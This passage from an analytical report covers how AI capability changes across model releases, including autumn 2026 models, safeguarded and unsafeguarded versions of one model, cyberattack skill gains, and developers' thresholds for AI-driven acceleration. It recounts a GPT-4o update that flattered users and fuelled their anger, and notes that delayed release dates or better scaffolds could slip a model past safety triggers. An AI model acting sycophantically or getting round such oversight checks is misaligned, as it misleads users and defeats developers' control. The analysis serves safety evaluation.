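| New number | Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | Jul 2026 | 157.7, 161.6 | +3.9 | 57 |
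| New number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | Jun 2026 | 152.2, 155.9 | +3.7 | 133 |
| New number | Gemini 1.5 to 2.0 Pro | Feb 2025 | 132.7, 135.6 | +2.9 | 134 |
| New number | DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | 146.5, 149.2 | +2.8 | 144 |
| New number | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 141.8, 142.3 | +0.5 | 87 |

Averaging the 32 steps by kind gives this:

| Name change | Steps | Average gain | Average wait | Gain per year |
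|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | 9 | 2.6 | 93 days | 10 |
| Point release | 16 | 3.9 | 94 days | 15 |
| New number | 7 | 4.2 | 136 days | 11 |

Average gains rise slightly with the size of the name change, but the groups overlap almost completely. Releases with new whole numbers also follow longer waits. After accounting for the wait, point releases brought the fastest progress, and new whole numbers did little better than updates with no new name. With so few steps and so much scatter, even these differences could be due to chance.

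The number of days since the previous release accounts for about a third of the variation in gains, while the kind of name change accounts for only about a twentieth. Two long DeepSeek steps contribute a lot to the first figure, partly because DeepSeek made releases in between that Epoch AI does not list. Without those two steps, the shares fall to about an eighth and a thirtieth, which leaves most of the variation to other causes, including error in the scores.

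The three point releases with the largest gains in the table are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. One cause of these gains was the ability to reason before answering, which each product line either gained for the first time or absorbed from another line with that release. Anthropic and Google introduced this new method of training and answering with only a fractional increase in version number. An observer who knew about the method would have predicted these gains better than one who knew only the model names.

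Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest case of a major new number with a small gain. It scored half a point above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nearly three months earlier, and the intervals around the two scores are almost the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 2.8 points when it got its new number in April 2026 and another 5.9 in August, when it got only a new date. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did not improve on GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 gained 3.7 points four weeks later. The point releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 11 points in eleven months, more than any single step in the table.

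### Error and selection in the scores

Many of the individual gains are too small to distinguish reliably from measurement error. If each score has an error of about 2 points either way and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has an error of nearly 3 points, and 15 of the 32 gains are smaller than that. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, since successive models are often scored on the same tests, which would make the differences more reliable than this calculation suggests. Even so, the 1.6-point fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 is not good evidence that Google released a worse model.

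Developers supply some of the underlying results and can pick the flattering ones. Epoch AI limits this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable. These checks are less effective when developers have tuned models to benchmarks or trained them on the questions. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do more of this tuning, so the DeepSeek gains are somewhat less certain than the others.

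Selection probably affects the updates under unchanged names most. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and its staff wrote at the index's launch that they prioritize frontier models. A quiet update that nobody thinks worth testing gets no score of its own. The developer therefore announced most of the updates in the top group or gave them a separate date, and the average for all updates under unchanged names could well be lower than 2.6 points. The table can show that large gains sometimes come without a new name, but it can't show how often this happens.

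### The releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra around the start of September 2026, less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model as "a new generation of intelligence". In the same announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, called its result on them a step change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 4-point gain over Sol was about twice the usual pace, but its score was almost exactly on Epoch AI's existing trend line, which gave 165 for early September.

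The gain also varied by subject. On Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, 3 points below Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis at first found no such gain. On launch day, it described Astra as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index, though better on a separate index for coding agents (text reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*). Artificial Analysis (2026) then revised the Intelligence Index, and by 9 September it scored Astra at 53, which was 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results most likely differ because of the choice of tests.

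The individual results show how such a choice can matter. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 59% to 40% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and cut the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%. It did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, where it took about half as many turns per task. OpenAI also warned that earlier exposure to test material may have affected some of Astra's benchmark results.

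Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. OpenAI therefore gained about 5 points between GPT-6 and the point release GPT-6.2, compared with 4 between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

Astra's score had meanwhile moved from 166 to 169, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model when new results come in. Subtracting Fable 5.1's earlier 164 from Fable 5.2's 174 is therefore misleading. Comparing both with Astra largely removes the problem. Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind Astra and Fable 5.2 was 5 points ahead, a gain of about 7 points in a few months, while the version number rose by only 0.1.

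The previous step, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, added only 1 or 2 points on the ECI. Anthropic had focused much of that release on lowering cost. According to company figures reported in *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage*, Fable 5.1 was about 25% cheaper than Fable 5 for typical work and up to 45% cheaper for agents. The capability gains from two successive 0.1 updates by the same company thus differed several-fold.

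The names of Google's autumn models don't indicate their order. The company released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October and Neon on 18 November, with a faster model called Hydrogen in between. Argon combined a new version number with a large gain. After a gap of more than seven months, it scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, Carbon took first place with 59, nine points ahead of Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Both models were Gemini 4, and Google initially gave only selected users access to them.

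Neon came three weeks after Carbon and scored 61, one point higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). But Neon reached 61 at an effort level above the highest one tested for Carbon. At the same level the two models tied, with Neon costing less than half as much per task at standard prices. Google places Neon between Hydrogen and Carbon, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). Neon was still a large step for ordinary users, because it replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026), and most of them had never had access to Carbon.

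The Artificial Analysis scores from September and November are not directly comparable. Carbon's 59 is on version 5 of the index, where Argon would score about 50 rather than the 53 it had at launch. GPT-6 Astra tied with Argon at 53 in September but now scores 57 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so the two models are about 7 points apart on later figures. On the November index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores somewhere between Neon's 61 and the 65 that *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports for Fable 5.2, putting it 4 to 8 points above GPT-6 Astra. Like the ECI, this indicates that the point release was a substantial step.

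Other testers disagree about the order of the November releases. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, despite finding it poor at software engineering. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A gain of 5 or 7 points is large by the index's history, but it may still leave a model below the level a particular user needs.

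### Fable and Mythos, two names for one model

The names Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 indicate who may use the model and under what restrictions. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the two share one base model, and *Behold Mythos!* described them as identical apart from Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says these safeguards block ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic had limited the earlier Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

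Anthropic kept the arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2. On 9 November it put Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans and kept Mythos 5.2 for vetted groups, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). The six named releases in five months came from three underlying models.

The safeguards complicate testing. When they block a request to Fable, a weaker model can answer instead, so Artificial Analysis labels its results for Fable 5.1 "max with fallback". A test of Fable on biology or hacking may therefore measure the safeguards and understate what the same weights can do under the name Mythos. To assess dangerous capabilities, a developer can test the underlying model once for both names, if it tests without the safeguards. It then has to test the safeguards separately, and again whenever it changes them.

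Such changes can happen without a release. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. The update came with no new version number, but legitimate users could get more out of the model afterwards. Capability scores cannot show whether the update also let through more harmful requests, because that depends on the safeguards.

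### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can also change a model's behaviour without changing its abilities much. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. It was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Epoch AI's data set has no score for this version. The two earlier GPT-4o updates in the table gained 0.3 points each, so this one probably would not have set off a trigger based on general capability either.

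OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added another reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

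The update went through OpenAI's usual checks before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to launch based on the evaluation and trial results, which it later called the wrong decision.

On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

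OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials had good results. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions before general release. It also said it would announce subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to find the change minor.

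This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders could not check how the company weighed the testers' doubts. If the account is right, more frequent assessments alone would not have prevented the failure, because OpenAI did assess the update but had no test for the behaviour that changed, and it overrode the people who noticed the change.

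## Claude Mythos Preview: testing whether a release broke the trend

The GPT-4o update changed a model's behaviour but barely changed its capability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the question was instead whether capability had jumped further than the trend predicted. This matters for safety policy because some developers treat a sharp acceleration as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

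### A restricted release

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic reported in the system card, its document describing the model's tests, that it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely. It had never done such a review before. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and 19 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

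In tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them with little human help. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded on every attempt at the 35 hacking challenges Anthropic took from another benchmark, Cybench, so that test could no longer measure its progress.

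Anthropic called this a "striking leap in cyber capabilities" and gave the model only to selected partners, to secure software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this restriction. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version had named the danger but set no threshold, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped it. Anthropic therefore made its most visible safety decision about the model outside its own thresholds, after seeing what the model could do.

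### The jump in hacking ability

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear leap only in building exploits.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one scale, much as it does for the ECI. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

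The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which models' scores still had room to rise. It instead counted serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into Project Glasswing, so some of the rise may only reflect people looking much harder. Earlier models were also good at the task. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw there, along with four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which could still matter a good deal in practice because people have to check what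 the model reports.

Part of the public disagreement arose because the name "Mythos Preview" covered two checkpoints. Testers ran some of the first benchmarks on an early checkpoint, and partners received a much stronger one in April. Epoch AI found the early checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5, so people who saw little difference between the two companies' models may have been right about the version they had results for. The analysis *How good is Mythos?* put the model level with GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, and at most a few weeks ahead of trend. Epoch AI's estimate probably deserves more weight, because it treats the checkpoints separately and includes newer tests that neither model had saturated.

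The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to Anterola and colleagues, the model completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts in an earlier evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. A newer checkpoint is a likely reason, but with so few attempts the difference could also be luck.

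### Thresholds for the pace of progress

Hacking is a single skill, but the thresholds for automated AI research concern the overall pace of AI progress. A model that can do such research might help build a better model, which could then do more of the research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, at which OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace continues for several months.

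There are likewise two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines dramatic acceleration as a doubled rate of progress, or two years' worth in one. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly growth factor. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold, not 18-fold.

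The table compares the acceleration thresholds, using the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce for Google DeepMind and for Anthropic's version 3.2.

| Policy | Required pace | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "generational" improvement in one fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 | The model causes it |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development |
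| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Double | The pace expected without significant help from AI | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend could lead to more acceleration |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Double | That same expected pace, and also the fastest extended pace seen without significant help from AI | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration |

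Anthropic has had trouble wording its threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic clarified this wording in version 3.1 after readers pointed out that it was ambiguous. It changed the threshold again in version 3.4, acknowledging in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July change covers cases where AI does much of the work but overall progress does not speed up. Suppose capability has been rising by 14 points a year and would now rise by only 7 without AI, but AI keeps it rising by 14. The pace is double what it would be without AI, which meets the first condition of version 3.2. Under version 3.4, it would also have to be double the fastest earlier pace, or 28 points a year if 14 was the fastest. Anthropic argues that in such a case other causes of slowdown may keep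 cancelling out AI's contribution, so runaway acceleration need not follow. That is a fair reading of the danger Anthropic wants to catch, but the revision also makes the threshold harder to reach, and a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without triggering it.

### Generations as a unit of measurement

OpenAI's threshold depends on the size of a "generational" improvement, for which OpenAI gives only an example, the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI says a fivefold speed-up might shorten such a step to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the normal pace. This roughly matches the gap of just over four months between the releases of o1 and o3.

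METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled 1.2 times from o1 to o3 and 4.6 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Someone who took "generational" to mean a new main version number would therefore expect nearly four times as much progress as OpenAI's example contains. The ratio to 2024 might be the same on either reading if the assessor used the same unit for both periods. But a developer would have to wait much longer to observe the larger step, and OpenAI would probably see few such steps in "several months".

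In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic says that the fastest past progress must have lasted "over at least three model generations", but it does not say whether Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 are three generations or all part of Claude 4. In Epoch AI's public data, the score rose by 21 points a year across three successive Opus releases, from 4.1 to 4.6, and by 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 5, which covers three main version numbers. Doubling these rates gives thresholds of about 42 and 26 points a year. Anthropic might exclude some of these models because AI contributed to them, and it uses its own version of the index. Still, the broader definition of a generation averages out the fast stretches and so makes the threshold easier to reach.

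### The fivefold test

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a test that uses scores and dates instead of generations. They wanted a minimum compatible with all three companies' wording that outsiders could check. Under their test, a model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

They compare each new leading model from a company with that company's previous one. If C is a model's score, t its release date and n its place in the sequence, the rate of improvement is

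r_n = (C_n − C_(n−1)) / (t_n − t_(n−1))

They divide this by a baseline rate, r_0. The company has crossed the threshold if the ratio is at least 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart.

A company that releases leading models every two months could never meet the second condition, however fast it progressed. For such companies, Anterola and colleagues count back k models instead of one:

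r_(n,k) = (C_n − C_(n−k)) / (t_n − t_(n−k))

If the pace has not been slowing, it is enough to compare a release with the most recent model at least three months older. The three-month gap keeps one good release from looking like a lasting acceleration. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro came 54 days after Gemini 2.0 Pro and gained 9 points on the public ECI. That is 61 points a year, more than four times Epoch AI's trend of 14. The gain over the release before Gemini 2.0 Pro, in September 2024, was 12 points in 188 days, or 1.7 times the trend.

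For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues used the scores in Anthropic's system card. They took their baseline from the period between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Comparison | Gain | Days | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 (145) to Mythos Preview (161) | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
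| Opus 4.6 (152) to Mythos Preview (161) | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

The relevant comparison is with Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.6 was less than three months old. Both ratios are well below 5. To cross the threshold over 134 days, Anthropic would have needed a gain of about 30 points, to a score of 175.

These scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. They are not comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. For example, Opus 4.6 gained 7 points over Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's scale but 5 on the public one. Anterola and colleagues had to read the numbers off a chart, but an error of 3 points in the gain from Opus 4.5 would put the ratio between 2.2 and 3.2, which would not change the conclusion.

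The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI, and Anterola and colleagues reconcile it with Anthropic's doubling by comparing the extra progress each implies. Doubling the rate of progress for a year adds one extra year of normal progress. A fivefold rate adds four extra years per year, so it adds the same amount in three months. They read OpenAI's "several months" as three to make the two match.

The thresholds are not interchangeable, even though they require equal extra progress. A company that kept up three times the normal pace for a year would make twice the extra progress that Anthropic's doubling requires, yet never trigger the fivefold test. Mythos Preview's pace was also between double and five times normal. In 134 days it gained about 10 points more than the baseline predicted, while a full year at double speed would add 16 extra points. The fivefold test misses such cases because Anterola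 and colleagues wanted a minimum that all three companies would accept and that each could exceed.

### The baseline and the dates

The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic later put its trend through Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year, which makes the ratios 3.2 and 4.0. Any baseline below 8.7 would have put Mythos Preview over the fivefold threshold when measured from Opus 4.5. A baseline that low is conceivable, since Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning was 6, though on its own scale.

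Anterola and colleagues' baseline is also somewhat high for a normal pace, since it ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which added reasoning and made an unusually large gain on Epoch AI's scale. They suggest fitting a trend either to 2024 or to 2018–2024. The longer period gives a more precise estimate but probably a slower pace, which would make the threshold easier to cross. They argue that a developer should keep the same period once it has picked one. If the baseline kept moving forward, a steady acceleration would raise it each year, and no single model might ever stand out.

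Anthropic's own measurement uses more than two models. It fits one straight line to Anthropic's leading models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. Across three breakpoints, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model would have looked like a break when it was released. It found the trend steady enough that a real break should be visible, but the lines are still fitted to only a few models. The error bars for Mythos Preview are large because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well.

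Release dates cause a separate problem, because a company can choose them. Suppose a model released after 134 days would score exactly 5 on the test. If the developer held it back for another two months, the ratio would drop to about 3.4 with no change to the model. Anterola and colleagues prefer the date when a model became available internally, and they suggest outside audits in case companies delay releases to stay under the threshold.

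Anthropic disclosed an internal date of 24 February for Mythos Preview. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 to that date gives 92 days, a rate of 63 points a year and a ratio of 3.9. Both the rate and the ratio are too high, because Opus 4.5 also existed before its release, and the version of Mythos Preview in use in February may have scored lower than 161. A fair calculation needs internal dates and scores for both models, which outsiders rarely have.

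### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed its own threshold, even though most of these ratios are above 2, because the threshold also requires that automation be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling. Anthropic does not want to count speedups that come from hiring more people or buying more chips. It uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration. If progress has not sped up at all, AI cannot have sped it up dramatically, but a faster pace is only a reason to investigate further.

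Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI was not the cause. The most direct was that the people involved, when interviewed, attributed the gains Anthropic could identify to human research done without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research is sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more detail.

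It also pointed out that the slope is backward-looking. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the slope is little guide to how much Mythos Preview can help build its successors. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about their own test and call it conservative for that reason. That kind of conservatism is a drawback in a safety trigger, because the trigger would fire one model late.

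A third argument concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, taking the geometric mean of widely varying answers. Anthropic thinks that research progress rises much more slowly than productivity, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would speed it up by only about 30%. That is well below a doubling, but the estimate depends on staff judging their own productivity correctly and on a relationship between productivity and progress that nobody has measured well.

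Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had checked only the positive claims, which biases the exercise.

The main reason for the decision was that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer relied on judgement for this because Mythos Preview had exceeded the best human performance on all the automated research tasks that Anthropic had once used to rule the danger out. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months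 of work on its scaffold. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Commentators offered another explanation that doesn't involve AI doing the research. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos Preview is roughly on trend after accounting for the time elapsed and a renewed ability to make models larger, though it regards that ability as itself a break in the trend. If so, Anthropic's threshold should not have triggered, because growth in compute is one of the causes it excludes.

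Anterola and colleagues think a faster pace may justify more safety measures whatever its cause, since other risks would then grow faster too. They are right about deciding when to test a model, because faster growth calls for a wider safety buffer. If Anthropic's pace had stayed at 43.6 points a year instead of 13.6, a company that tested every six months and took a month to respond would have needed a buffer of about 25 points instead of 8, even if people had done all the research. Knowing the cause matters for the narrower question of whether the growth is likely to feed on itself.

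### Later models

One model can't show whether a trend has changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and raised the concern that this might be the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not support this. Anthropic's figures, quoted in a comment on that paper, put Opus 4.7 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, or about five months ahead.

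The commenter took this to mean that Mythos Preview had probably not sped up Anthropic's research much. The evidence is weak, because Opus 4.7 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, about seven weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not advance Anthropic's frontier and would not count in either the fivefold test or Anthropic's slope ratio.

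The same was true in May of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) judged not to advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research and still short of the threshold for acceleration caused by AI. In September, Anthropic again assessed the risk from automated AI research as low for Mythos 5.1, which it considered well below the level of its human researchers and engineers.

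Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check on the following months. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, less than three months after Fable 5.1, so the comparison starts from Fable 5 in June. Over those five months, Anthropic's best model gained about 8 or 9 points, or about 20 points a year. That is roughly one and a half times the recent trend of 14 points a year. Against the older pace of 6 points a year, it would be more than three times as fast, which is above Anthropic's doubling but below the fivefold threshold.

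## Capability gains from tools, scaffolds, inference compute and fine-tuning

The comparisons so far have been between a model and its successor. A system can also become more capable while its model stays the same or changes only slightly.

### Improving a finished model

Tools let a model hand over work it does badly. A language model often makes mistakes when it multiplies large numbers, but it can pass the numbers to a calculator and copy the result. A scaffold organises the model's work. A model that writes a program in one attempt may leave a small mistake in it, but a scaffold can run the program and return the error message so that the model can correct the mistake.

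More inference compute lets a model think for longer or try again. If it solves a puzzle one time in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Someone still has to recognise the right answer. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A developer could fine-tune a general model on several thousand completed tax returns to make it better at preparing them.

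Small improvements of this kind add up on long tasks. A model with 95% accuracy per step completes a 32-step task 19% of the time. If a scaffold checks every step, catches half the errors and lets the model redo those steps once, the error rate per step falls to about 2.6%, and the model completes the task 43% of the time without any change to its weights.

### The compute-equivalent gain

These methods help with different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. To calculate it, researchers measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the method, then estimate the training compute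 C′ that a model without the method would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. Each case gives a lower bound on how much additional training compute the enhancement is worth. For instance, Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters and learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those questions the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

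Some of their other estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
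| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and many as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. At that scale, fine-tuning with 0.1% of the training compute, as Toolformer did, would cost around $50,000, excluding staff costs. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model.

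Converting a performance gain into an equivalent increase in compute is often unreliable. One method assumes that performance rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points above a simpler agent, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with roughly ten times the compute, had added 15 points. By this method, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. The multiplier would have been about 90 if the step to GPT-4 had added 20 points, and about 8,000 if it had added 10. Davidson and colleagues had only two data points for this slope and called the estimate very uncertain.

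The problem is worst where extra training barely helps, because even a modest improvement then equals an enormous amount of compute. By the same method, the fine-tuning on scientific text is worth 1,700 on a hard mathematics benchmark, and 1.2 million when the model also takes a majority vote among its answers. On two easier benchmarks, the fine-tuning alone is worth 5. Davidson and colleagues found some of the high figures implausible. The unit is meaningless when no amount of training would be enough, as with an agent that needs a web browser to complete its task.

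Other problems push the estimates up. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best, and some of the larger models in the comparisons had too little training data for their size, which made them easier to beat. Gains also vary with the size of the model, and Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns from combining methods, so combining a fivefold gain with a tenfold one probably gives less than a fiftyfold gain. Most importantly for safety, a gain on arithmetic doesn't show how much a model would gain on a biological or hacking task. The estimates are good evidence that cheap enhancements can matter as much as a much larger training run, but they don't reliably show how much a particular enhancement adds to a particular danger.

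### A fivefold scaffold and a fourfold buffer

Suppose a developer raises the alarm when its model reaches a quarter of the effective compute at which it would be dangerous. This leaves a fourfold margin, the same growth that Anthropic's older policy allowed before new tests. Someone then builds a scaffold that improves performance on the dangerous task as much as five times the training compute would. The system now performs like a model with 1.25 times the compute at the dangerous level. It has passed that level without a new model, training run or release.

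In the formula for the safety buffer, this gain belongs to e, the term for better elicitation. Compute factors multiply, so the formula uses their logarithms. The fourfold buffer is 2 doublings and the scaffold's fivefold gain is 2.3, so the scaffold alone uses up the buffer even if the developer never trains the model further and responds to the alarm immediately.

Only improvement beyond the scaffold used in testing counts. If the developer had tested the model with a scaffold worth a factor of three, the better scaffold, worth a factor of five, would add only 5/3, or about 1.7. That would leave a factor of 2.4 for further training and the time the response takes. So e depends on how good the tests were and how much the methods improve afterwards.

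### Same model, different scaffold

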